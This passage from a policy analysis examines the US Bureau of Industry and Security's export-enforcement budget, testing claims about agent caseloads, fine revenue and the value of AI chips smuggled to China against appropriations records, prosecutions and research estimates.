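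How much this matters depends on the mix of cases, which BIS did not publish. Suppose half of its cases are routine matters that take hardly any time and that the FBI would never open. Each BIS agent would then have 11 or 12 substantial cases, a little above the FBI and HSI range. To bring that down to 8, the middle of the range, BIS would need about 66 more agents, not 193. If nearly all of its cases are as demanding as the FBI's, the request looks reasonable or even low. The caseload comparison is therefore decent evidence that BIS needs more agents, but weak evidence for the specific figure of 193.

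BIS also left out the obvious alternative of having larger agencies do more of the work. The FBI has 12,902 agents, according to the Department of Justice's *FY 2027 Budget Request at a Glance*. Moving 1% of them to export cases would add 129 investigators, nearly as many as BIS had in total. They would have to give up other work and learn a complicated set of rules, and they could not impose BIS's administrative penalties. Hiring specialists may well be the better choice, but BIS did not compare the costs.

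### Why the House and Senate disagreed

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the request before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in June 2025. Axios reported that the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, supported more money for BIS but objected that the same budget would cut the National Science Foundation's funding for chip research by 54%. Kamlager-Dove argued that the United States could not win the AI race just by slowing China down.

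The dispute was more about the rest of the budget than about BIS. The administration wanted to cut the bill that funds BIS, the Justice Department and the science agencies by 18%, to $67.7 billion. BIS was one of the few exceptions, and its proposed 59% increase was the largest percentage increase that the Congressional Research Service listed.

In July, the appropriations committees published bills with very different figures. The table compares the amount at each stage, in millions of dollars, with the official 2025 budget and with what BIS had if OMB never released the $20 million.

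| Stage | BIS budget | Increase over $191 million | Increase over $171 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration's request | 303 | 112 (59%) | 132 (77%) |
| House committee bill | 303 | 112 (59%) | 132 (77%) |
| Senate committee bill | 211 | 20 (10%) | 40 (23%) |
| Enacted law | 235 | 44 (23%) | 64 (37%) |

The House committee's Republican majority largely shared the administration's priorities, although it rejected some of the deepest cuts. Its bill would have reduced the Commerce Department's budget by $264 million, according to Axios (2025). Since BIS would have gained $112 million, the rest of the department would have lost $376 million. According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, the bill would also eliminate thousands of federal agents and analysts. That description is partisan, but such cuts would matter for BIS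 because it relies on the FBI and federal prosecutors to help bring its criminal cases.

The Senate committee approved its bill by 19 votes to 10, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*. Its reasons for giving BIS only $211 million are less clear. The passage on BIS in the Senate Appropriations Committee's report on the bill, *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), does not mention the 193 agents or their caseloads, so the committee neither accepted nor rejected the argument for hiring them.

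The committee cited limited resources, but these can't fully explain why it didn't match the House figure for BIS. It did have an expensive priority of its own, keeping the science agencies at about $33.9 billion when the administration had wanted to cut them to $22.7 billion. But the same bill gave the Commerce Department $486 million more than in 2025, and only $20 million of that went to BIS. Matching the House figure would have taken another $92 million, about 0.1% of the bill, so the committee could have found the money if it had made the agents a higher priority.

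Distrust may have played a part. The committee complained that the Commerce Department, NASA and the National Science Foundation had not provided substantive plans for spending their 2025 money, and it restricted their freedom to move funds between accounts. It did not link this to the figure for BIS, but senators who could not find out how the department was spending its existing budget had reason to be cautious about funding 226 new enforcement positions at once.

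The committee gave BIS more work, asking for eight reports, plans and briefings on subjects ranging from Chinese lidar companies to plant breeding. One was a plan for paying whistleblowers who report illegal exports, particularly of AI chips. BIS would pay the rewards only after a tip had led to successful enforcement, whereas hiring an agent doesn't guarantee results. A good tip from inside a company could also save months of investigation. But someone would have to sort the good tips from the bad, and BIS said its agents already had more leads than they could follow.

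Negotiators from the two chambers released a compromise on January 5, 2026. The House passed it by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, and the White House supported it. Trump signed it on January 23, as the trade lawyer McPherson (2026) noted. The law gave BIS $235 million, which was much closer to the Senate's figure than to the House's.

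Both parties presented the increase as a success. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, a summary by the Republican majority, lists it among the bill's main achievements, as a way to combat "the malign activities of foreign adversaries". Senate Democrats put more emphasis on legal sales. Their summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Bill*, states that at least $10 million of the $44 million increase was for enforcing export licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, an AI processor, when the end users are in China. That means checking that licensed buyers keep to their terms, which is different work from catching smugglers, though the same officers may do both.

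### What the increase bought

BIS put most of the new money into enforcement. The table compares what it had, requested and received. The fiscal 2026 figures in the last column come from Kessler's July 2026 testimony.

| Export Enforcement | Before | Requested for 2026 | Actual 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $86 million | $192 million | $122 million |
| Positions | 247 | 473 | 299 |
| Staff abroad | 12 | 30 | 25 |
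| Special agents | About 150 | About 343 | Not published |

Export Enforcement got 34% of the extra money it had asked for but only 23% of the extra positions. The increase works out at about $692,000 per added position, compared with $469,000 in the request. This is probably partly because BIS had to cover rising costs for its existing staff. The request had allowed nothing for this. It added the new positions to the unchanged 2024 budget, as if salaries and rents would stay the same for two years.

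The overseas posts, which tend to be expensive, may be another reason. The request refers to 12 export control officers and Kessler to 25 "enforcement officials stationed overseas". These groups may not match exactly, but if they do, BIS added 13 of the 18 officers it wanted abroad. If those 13 were among the 52 new positions, at most 39 were left for agents in the United States, a fifth of the 193 that BIS had requested.

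That might have been sensible, given how few officers BIS had abroad, but it would reduce caseloads much less, and BIS had used those caseloads to justify the request. With 39 more agents and the same 3,450 cases, the average would fall from 23 cases per agent to about 18.

Even this assumes that BIS has filled the positions, and it does not appear to have published how many agents it has hired. Some positions may still be vacant, because the budget became law late and new agents need background checks and training before they can take on cases. BIS was at least under less pressure to hire quickly, because Congress set no deadline for spending $94 million of its budget.

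In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff still had more cases and leads than they could handle, and more than their counterparts at similar agencies. His prepared testimony did not include a new average caseload, which could have helped members begin to judge whether the first increase was working before they decided on the next.

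## The claim that agents pay for themselves through fines

Officials from both recent administrations have argued that export enforcement brings in more money than it costs. Matthew Axelrod, who ran Export Enforcement under President Biden, called it "a pretty good return on investment", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). In its fiscal 2026 budget request, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that each special agent had generated an average of more than $3.3 million a year in penalties since 2012. In 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that agents "bring between 3 and 10 times their cost in fines annually", as quoted in *More Guards, No Guides* (2026), advice to exporters from the law firm Sheppard Mullin.

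If new agents really earn several times their cost, Congress should hire them even if they do nothing for security.

### What new agents would have to earn

The administration wants nearly $152 million in fiscal 2027 for another 290 agents and 23 support staff, according to Roll Call, or about $485,000 per position. To bring in three to ten times their cost, the range Lutnick gave, the new staff would have to add between $456 million and about $1.5 billion a year to what existing staff bring in. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 lists total civil and criminal penalties of about $16 million in calendar 2024 and $324 million in 2025. Even the low end of Lutnick's range is 40% more than the whole agency brought in during 2025.

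Breaking even is a more modest test. It would take $152 million a year in fines, which is less than half of the 2025 total but more than nine times the 2024 total, so whether agents would break even depends largely on which year is closer to normal. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald 2025) calculated that the median annual total since 1996 was $13 million, adjusted for inflation. The table compares these figures with Export Enforcement's budget of $86 million.

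| | Penalties ($ millions) | Multiple of the $86 million budget |
|---|---|---|
| Median year since 1996 | 13 | 0.15 |
| 2024 | 16 | 0.19 |
| 2025 | 324 | 3.8 |
| 150 agents at $3.3 million each | 495 | 5.8 |

The enforcement budget was smaller in 2010, but still more than four times the median year's penalties. Fiscal 2016 was somewhat above the median, with $23 million in administrative penalties and $274,500 in criminal fines, according to BIS (2024). Criminal fines in fiscal 2020 totaled $111,200, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Enforcement Measures See Big Jump*.

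Penalties in 2025 worked out at $2.2 million for each of BIS's roughly 150 agents, a third below the average BIS claims for the period since 2012, even though BIS presented 2025 as a major advance in enforcement. That average is higher because it includes a few enormous penalties.

### How much depends on one company

The largest penalties came from ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. In March 2017 (misdated to 2018 in BIS's request) ZTE agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. In June 2018 it agreed to pay another $1 billion, after BIS found that ZTE had made false statements about disciplining the employees responsible.

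BIS's other landmark settlements are much smaller. The hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million in 2023 over sales to the Chinese company Huawei. Cadence, which makes chip design software, settled for $95 million in July 2025. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, settled for $252 million in February 2026.

Together with ZTE's penalties, these settlements come to $2.84 billion between March 2017 and mid-2026. If BIS had 150 agents throughout, that is about $2 million per agent per year, or four times the cost of a new position. Without ZTE, it is about $460,000, slightly less than a new position costs. Ordinary cases and criminal fines would probably raise the second figure above the cost of a position, but not close to three times that cost. Whether the past decade supports Lutnick's claim therefore depends largely on whether ZTE is included.

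A few cases can also dominate a single year. In fiscal 2025, BIS's cases led to $279 million in civil penalties, criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, and two of them made up 89% of that total. Cadence accounted for $174 million, including a $78 million court fine on top of its civil penalty. An aircraft fraud case against a helicopter company and a co-defendant, whose offences included employing mechanics without certificates, added $75 million. The remaining cases, including more than 60 other convictions and nine other civil penalties, brought in about $30 million, roughly a third of the enforcement budget. The median civil penalty was $1.1 million.

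The pattern continued in fiscal 2026. Sheppard Mullin reports that BIS imposed over $258 million in civil penalties in the first six and a half months. Applied Materials accounted for about 98% of that sum. Sheppard Mullin predicts that such totals will become the baseline, and large settlements do seem to have become more common. In July 2026 Kessler listed three from the previous year, the third being a $36 million settlement with Bosch. BIS may well earn more in the next few years than in its median year, but three settlements are too few to show how much more.

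### Which penalties BIS counts

BIS did not define the penalties behind its $3.3 million average, but it very probably included money that courts or other agencies imposed in joint cases. For 150 agents, the average implies about $6.4 billion in penalties from 2012 to 2024. Even if BIS had only 100 agents on average, it implies $4.3 billion. ZTE and Seagate account for $2.5 billion, and penalties in ordinary years add little. The rest, well over $1 billion, must come from other large cases, yet the largest stand-alone administrative penalty in BIS's history was Seagate's $300 million.

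In the ZTE case, BIS's own share of the $1.19 billion in penalties was $661 million, of which it suspended $300 million. The rest came from settlements with the Justice and Treasury departments.

BIS can reasonably cite joint cases, since its agents worked on them. But if every agency in a joint case claimed the full fine, each could appear to pay for itself while the government as a whole lost money on the investigation.

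The same problem affects the 2025 total, two-thirds of which came from criminal cases. BIS (2026) used a narrower measure for fiscal 2025, reporting that enforcement cost $87 million and generated $192 million. The $192 million matches the year's civil penalties plus criminal fines, without forfeitures or restitution. By this measure, enforcement returned 2.2 times its cost, which is below the bottom of Lutnick's range even though 2025 was one of the agency's better years.

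The government can also collect penalties later than it announces them, or collect only part of them. Seagate got five years to pay. BIS suspended half of Cadence's civil penalty until the company paid its criminal fine, and BIS usually ends up waiving the suspended part in such arrangements. If it waives Cadence's, civil penalties for fiscal 2025 would fall from $108 million to about $60 million, which would not cover Export Enforcement's budget.

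Lutnick gave another figure at a Senate hearing in April 2026, when Senator Jerry Moran asked how BIS was spending the $44 million increase it had just received. According to Rev's transcript, *Commerce Department Budget Hearing*, Lutnick said BIS was hiring more law enforcement officers and earned significantly more than it spent, with $308 million in fines the previous year. He did not explain what that total included, and it is $16 million lower than the one in the annual report.

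### Would the next agent earn as much as the average?

Even an accurate average would not show how much another 290 agents would bring in through fines. Suppose 150 agents bring in $300 million a year, an average of $2 million each, but $250 million of it comes from two huge cases that BIS would have pursued with any number of staff. Another agent could add only to the remaining $50 million, which averages about $333,000 per agent, less than a new position costs.

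Penalties rose about twentyfold from 2024 to 2025 while the enforcement budget stayed flat, which suggests a real problem for the claim. A larger staff can't explain much of the rise, since hiring had barely begun. Tougher policy may explain part of it. In March 2025 Lutnick promised a dramatic increase in enforcement, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Expect Dramatic Increase in Export Penalties, Commerce Secretary Says* (2025). The timing of a few long investigations may explain the rest.

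However, an additional agent could plausibly bring in more in fines than the average one if overworked agents are letting large cases expire. BIS told Congress that its agents had so many cases that they collected less in fines than they could have. Gregory Dunlap, a former head of its Los Angeles field office, expected a bigger budget to mean faster investigations and scrutiny of more exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). Speed matters because BIS generally has five years from a violation to bring a case. David Peters, who now heads Export Enforcement, supports extending the limit to ten. BIS could test whether large cases are expiring by counting the cases it has lost to the time limit and estimating the fines they might have brought, but it has not published such figures.

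The best-measured parallel is tax enforcement by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *Trends in the Internal Revenue Service's Funding and Enforcement* (2020), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an extra $20 billion for enforcement over ten years would raise $61 billion, and an extra $40 billion would raise $103 billion. The first $20 billion would return about three times its cost and the second about twice, because the IRS would pursue the most promising cases first.

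Boning, Hendren, Sprung-Keyser and colleagues (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, reached a more favourable result from past audits. Using the IRS's internal records of costs and revenue, they found that each dollar spent on audits initially brought in $2.17 on average, and $6.30 for the richest 0.1% of taxpayers. To estimate the marginal return, they studied a period when budget cuts reduced the number of audits by about 40%. The audits the IRS gave up would have earned more per dollar than the average audit, mainly because they would have cost less. So returns don't necessarily fall as an enforcement agency grows.

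Either result would support hiring more tax auditors. But the IRS has carried out hundreds of thousands of audits in a year, so its average does not depend on a single case as large as ZTE, and it has a good idea of which taxpayers owe large sums. BIS imposed ten civil penalties in fiscal 2025. The tax research shows that enforcement can pay for itself at the margin, but not that export enforcement does.

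BIS could get some evidence on whether agents pay for themselves by comparing fines from the offices that gained agents in fiscal 2026 with fines from those that did not. It would have to exclude the few largest settlements, because otherwise one office that happened to get a very large one would determine the result. It would also need several years of data because investigations are slow.

### Where the money goes

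BIS can't spend the fines it imposes. Axelrod said the money goes to a Justice Department forfeiture fund or the Treasury's general fund. Most federal criminal fines go by law to the Crime Victims Fund, which pays for services such as shelters, and restitution goes to the victims of the particular crime. BIS's appropriation lets it keep payments for materials and services it provides, but not fines.

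The appropriations committees get no credit for the fines either, because budget rules treat penalties as revenue for the government as a whole and don't subtract them from the recorded cost of BIS's appropriation. Scorekeeping rules, which determine how Congress measures the cost of a bill, also exclude revenue that an agency might raise if it had more money to enforce existing law. This exclusion is sensible because such forecasts are uncertain and any enforcement agency could use them to make its budget look free.

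Congress applied the rule to a much larger sum in 2022, when it gave the IRS about $80 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office expected the money to bring in considerably more than it cost, but left the extra revenue out of the bill's official score. The committees would likewise have to fit the full $152 million for BIS under their spending ceiling, even if they fully accepted Lutnick's claim.

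Congress can change this. The Patent and Trademark Office, which is also part of the Commerce Department, collects fees that offset its appropriation. The spending caps of the 2010s allowed extra money for work that was expected to save more than it cost, such as reviewing disability benefits and fighting health care fraud. Congress could make a similar exception for BIS, or let it use some of the penalties it collects, as a Senate bill would do to reward informants. But giving BIS a direct financial interest in fines could affect which cases it chooses.

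### The companies that can pay

Suppose an agent has time for only one of two cases. In the first, a reseller in Southeast Asia has used a shell company to send $100 million worth of AI chips to China. In the second, an established American manufacturer has shipped $30 million worth of less sensitive equipment to a restricted buyer. The maximum penalty is usually twice the value of the transaction, which would be $200 million in the first case and $60 million in the second. But the shell company has no money and its owner is abroad, so the second case would bring in far more, even though the first might do more to stop chip smuggling.

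Grunewald illustrates the same difficulty with real cases. Chip smuggling often seems to involve small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. BIS may need a foreign government's help to punish them, and they may be unable to pay a fine proportional to the value of the chips they moved.

BIS's fiscal 2025 cases show that prosecuting serious diversion can bring in little money. One defendant received 40 months in prison for conspiring to send parts used in drones and guided missiles to Russia, with no fine listed. Another, who sent semiconductor manufacturing equipment to a restricted Chinese company, received four months and a $5,000 fine. In total, courts sentenced defendants in BIS cases to 2,668 months in prison, which may have deterred other smugglers but doesn't count as revenue.

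The biggest chip case so far has not produced a fine either. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion in servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. BIS helped lead the investigation. If the charges are true, breaking up this scheme could matter more than the Cadence and Applied Materials settlements combined. A court may eventually order large forfeitures, but an agency that judged its agents by the fines they brought in each year would have had little reason to assign them to this case.

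The conflict is only partial, because established companies can also do serious harm. Cadence supplied chip design technology to a Chinese military university that was using an alias, and BIS linked the buyers to China's nuclear weapons programme. Investigating a large American supplier can also cut off many smugglers at once, if it makes the supplier check its customers properly. But revenue is a poor guide to which of these cases matter. The helicopter fraud brought in more than twice as much as all the cases other than Cadence combined.

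A revenue target could also discourage work that prevents violations, because that work brings in no fines. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) notes that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen. BIS still helps companies comply, however. In fiscal 2025 it answered 35,516 calls and emails from exporters, about 15% more than the year before.

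### Whether large fines change behaviour

Defenders reply that large fines are useful even against companies that never meant to help a smuggler. Axelrod argued that BIS can tell companies to invest in compliance, but that a large penalty against a company that didn't is often what persuades them. Kessler told Congress that too many businesses used to see export penalties as a cost of doing business.

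The logic is sound, and some past fines do look low. Suppose a company makes a 30% profit on an illegal sale and faces a fine of twice the sale's value if BIS catches it. The company can expect to lose money on the sale once the chance of getting caught exceeds 15%. If the fine is only 3% of the sale's value, the company still profits even if BIS catches it every time.

Actual fines have varied widely relative to the value of the goods. GlobalFoundries, a chip manufacturer, paid $500,000 over $17.1 million of silicon wafers, or about 3% of their value, after reporting the shipments itself. Cadence's civil penalty was about twice the value of its sales. Haas Automation paid $1.5 million over machine parts worth $29,254. Its fine could be that large because it had 42 violations, and the fixed maximum, $374,474 in 2025 after adjustment for inflation, applies to each one, according to BIS's *Penalties*.

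Low fines for companies that report themselves can be good policy. Exyte paid $1.5 million when the maximum was over $5 million, partly because it had disclosed its violations, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). Such discounts reduce revenue, but they encourage companies to reveal violations that BIS might never find. If BIS needed fines to justify its budget, it would have a reason to offer smaller discounts.

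Tax audits provide good evidence that enforcement changes behaviour. Boning and colleagues used randomly selected audits to compare audited taxpayers with similar people who were not audited. Over the following years, the audited taxpayers were deterred from underpaying, and the extra tax they paid was worth at least three times the revenue from the initial audit. If export penalties had anything like that effect, counting only the fines would greatly understate what agents achieve.

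For export controls, the evidence that penalties deter violations is mostly the judgement of officials and lawyers. BIS's annual report describes the 2025 penalties as restoring deterrence, but supports this with counts of penalties, indictments and arrests. Indictments rose from 112 to 162, which shows more enforcement but not whether companies broke the rules less often. Better evidence would be random inspections finding fewer violations, or a lasting improvement in customer screening at companies BIS had fined, compared with similar companies it had not fined.

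Deterrence would also undermine the revenue forecast. If the settlements with Cadence and Applied Materials persuade other large companies to comply, BIS's income from fines should eventually fall. The new agents could bring in at least $456 million a year indefinitely only if American companies kept committing very large violations despite the fines.

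## Comparing the budget with the value of the chips it protects

Export enforcement agents could be worth hiring for the diversion they prevent, even if they never bring in enough fines to cover their salaries. Advocates usually make this case by comparing BIS's budget with a much larger sum, at first the cost of military aircraft and later the value of chips smuggled to China. The comparison with chips is closer to what Congress has to decide.

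### Helicopters and fighter jets

At the 2022 launch of the CSIS plan for better data systems, Gregory Allen said BIS could have the technology and staff it needed for "a helicopter or two", Nextgov reported. He meant about $45 million a year. The Foundation for American Innovation wrote that Congress could meet BIS's fiscal 2025 request with a quarter of the cost of one F-35 fighter. That amount covers only the $32 million increase BIS wanted and implies a price of $128 million per aircraft.

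These sums are tiny compared with the defence budget, though $32 million is harder to fit into the bill that funds BIS. The comparisons also don't show whether the spending would be effective, since they would be the same for any programme with the same cost.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a June 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares the budget with smugglers' earnings instead. It puts the likely profit from just three reported cases at $140 million, about 2.5 times the $55 million it gives for BIS's annual enforcement budget. With GAO's figure of $86 million for Export Enforcement in fiscal 2024, the multiple is 1.6. Either way, smugglers can afford shell companies, bribes and good lawyers, but that doesn't show that a larger BIS would stop them.

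The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) made a broader version of the argument in a letter to the appropriations committees, writing that every dollar spent on BIS enforcement helps protect far larger American investments in AI. That could be true even if additional spending protected almost nothing. The value of the increase depends on how much diversion there is and how much of it the extra money would prevent.

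### Smuggling in 2024

CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain input to produce a range of totals.

The model covered two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches of chips from resellers in third countries and ship them onward. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud computing company abroad as a front, order large volumes directly from server makers or chip companies, and send part of each order to China. CNAS based the number of fronts and the size of their orders on reported cases where it could, but there were few such cases.

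As a rough check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts usually treat as the standard unit. CNAS warned that these data were patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and different sellers may advertise the same chips.

CSIS supported its case for a bigger budget by citing eight smuggling networks that The Information found. If each network made only one $100 million deal, a minimum estimate of the total is $800 million. That is more than four times BIS's entire annual budget at the time, though the deals may have been spread over more than one year.

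### What prosecutors have charged

Since late 2025 the Justice Department has brought several cases that provide firmer figures on chip smuggling. In December 2025 it announced Operation Gatekeeper. According to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Houston businessman and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The businessman and his company pleaded guilty. Prosecutors allege that in a related scheme, workers in American warehouses replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The government seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, so even in this successful case it probably recovered less than a third of the value.

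The Super Micro indictment is much larger and concerns $2.5 billion worth of servers. A company in Southeast Asia bought them in 2024 and 2025, allegedly at the defendants' direction, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they have not given a total for what reached the country. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026).

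In the indictment, prosecutors also allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to fool the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of them to prepare for a visit by the Commerce Department. Security cameras filmed two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas. If BIS uses new money to send more officers abroad, their visits will accomplish little unless the officers can tell a working server from a replica.

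Other cases vary widely in size. In October 2026, agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on suspicion of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). In Florida, prosecutors charged four people (Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Fortune reported that their scheme sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China and that authorities stopped two more attempts. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes a plan to send chips through Thailand that was worth only "millions of dollars".

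The three largest smuggling cases total about $3 billion over roughly two years. That is partly an overstatement, because most of it is unproven and some of the servers may have stayed in Southeast Asia. But it also excludes smugglers who haven't been caught.

### The newest estimates

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, tries to correct for both problems in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is a measure of computing power, so one newer chip can count as two or more.

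Epoch AI started with public allegations of smuggling that totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false reports and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. With no data on detection rates for chip smuggling, it relied partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Lowering the assumed share from 80% to 10% would multiply the result by eight. Epoch AI then combined this estimate with a second one, based on how many black-market sellers operate in China and how much they sell.

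Its yearly figures are close to earlier ones from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. The table shows numbers of chips, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The three estimates share methods and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk built its estimate on the one from CNAS, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model for its count of sellers. All three also rely on much of the same press reporting.

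Customs data offer a more independent check. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is $1.6 billion a year through a single country. Some of it may not be smuggling, because trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit. But the gap wouldn't include servers declared as other goods, and CNAS notes that some smugglers label their shipments as tea or toys.

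The totals depend heavily on a disputed case involving one company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion or more from 2023 to November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company, it could not find about 50,000 of these chips, which make up around 40% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Epoch AI's estimate allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China, but it should still come down if Nvidia is right.

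The figure may also be too low. Grunewald cites a report by The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange at least $7.5 billion in shipments through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 restricted chips into China. That is nearly as many as Epoch AI's median estimate for the whole trade in 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate on December 3, 2026, but *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire 2026) found his answers evasive and concluded that nobody yet knows how many chips reached China.

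### How much smuggling would the extra money have to prevent?

The administration wants to spend $179 million more on enforcement in fiscal 2027. Suppose, for illustration, that smugglers move $4 billion worth of chips a year, or 140,000 chips at about $28,000 each. The extra spending would have to prevent 4.5% of that smuggling for the market value of the chips stopped to equal what it costs. If smugglers move only $2 billion worth, it would have to prevent 9%.

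This calculation assumes that China goes without every chip BIS stops. If smugglers buy replacements, BIS has to stop more chips to achieve the same result. The share of smuggled chips it needs to stop is the cost of the budget increase divided by the product of the value of the chips smuggled in a year and the fraction of stopped chips that smugglers don't replace.

| Chips smuggled per year | None replaced | Half replaced | 90% replaced |
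|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 18% | 36% | Impossible |
| $2 billion | 9% | 18% | 90% |
| $4 billion | 4.5% | 9% | 45% |
| $8 billion | 2.2% | 4.5% | 22% |

The last row is close to Epoch AI's median for 2025, since 280,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $8.4 billion. If the number smuggled were 10,000, the bottom of the CNAS range for 2024, the budget increase would have to prevent 64% of smuggling even if nobody replaced the blocked chips. The 10,000 figure now looks unlikely to be right, because the Super Micro case alone may involve several times as many chips.

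The case for the increase looks strongest when smuggling is concentrated and fast. In the weeks that prosecutors singled out, the Super Micro defendants allegedly sent about $170 million worth of servers to China per week. Ending the scheme one week sooner would have kept out of China servers with a market value close to the $179 million cost of the increase. By contrast, BIS would need three or four more seizures like the one in Operation Gatekeeper every year to reach that amount.

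The calculation is weakest on whether more agents would achieve either. None of the smuggling estimates measures how the trade responds to enforcement. A 4.5% reduction may well be modest, but no one has used an experiment or a past budget increase to show that BIS can deliver one. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the FBI agents and prosecutors who would work on the extra cases.

### Why market price is not strategic value

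When BIS stops a $30,000 chip from reaching China, the benefit to the United States is the harm prevented, not the chip's price. That benefit might be nothing if the buyer would have used the chip to recommend videos, or worth far more than $30,000 if the buyer would have used it to help design a weapon.

One way to avoid the problem is to ask how much keeping each chip out of China would have to be worth to American security to justify the budget increase. If smugglers move 280,000 chips a year and the increase prevents 5% of that, it keeps out 14,000 chips at a cost of about $12,800 each. At 1%, the cost is $64,000 each. Whether these costs seem worthwhile depends on how important one thinks the controls are.

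Analysts have tried to measure strategic value more directly by estimating how much smuggling adds to China's computing power. CNAS estimated that smuggled chips provided between 1% and 40% of the AI training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%. Epoch AI's median estimate is that they provided about a third of China's total computing power through the end of 2025. The smuggled share would be about a quarter using the total of 2.7 million H100-equivalents cited in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which includes China's access to Western cloud computing.

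These are large shares because China gets so little from other sources. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 without American exports to China or smuggling. The ratio would fall to about 21 if smuggling increased China's supply by half, and to about 15 if it doubled that supply. The United States would still be far ahead, so how much the smuggling matters depends on whether China needs to match American computing power or only to have enough for particular purposes.

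Another approach is to convert computing power into time. Advocates often argue that the controls delay China without estimating by how much, but a simple model gives a rough estimate. Suppose China's stock of computing power doubles every year. Losing a third of it, roughly the share smuggled so far, would set China back about seven months. But the budget increase would not stop all smuggling. If it had kept out 5% of the computing power smuggled in 2025, China would have ended the year with about 1.2% less in total, a delay of about six days. Slower growth would make the delay somewhat longer, and better algorithms could make up for part of it.

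Six days for $179 million is about $30 million per day. Whether that is a good price depends on how the United States uses the time. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) reports McGuire's argument for gaining time to upgrade encryption that advanced AI could threaten. Several months might help a lot with that, but six days would hardly help. This argument therefore supports a larger budget only if enforcement can prevent a large part of the smuggling, or if small delays add up over many years.

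The evidence of military use involves far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. C4ADS counted only chips named in public records, so the true number must be higher.

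If dozens of chips are enough for some military research, though, reducing the total supply will do little to stop it, because a weapons laboratory can outbid a start-up for the chips that remain. BIS would do better to investigate suppliers to particular institutions, even when the deals are too small to affect any estimate of market value. To limit China's ability to train the largest AI models, BIS should instead investigate the biggest smuggling networks.

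### Can smugglers replace the chips they lose?

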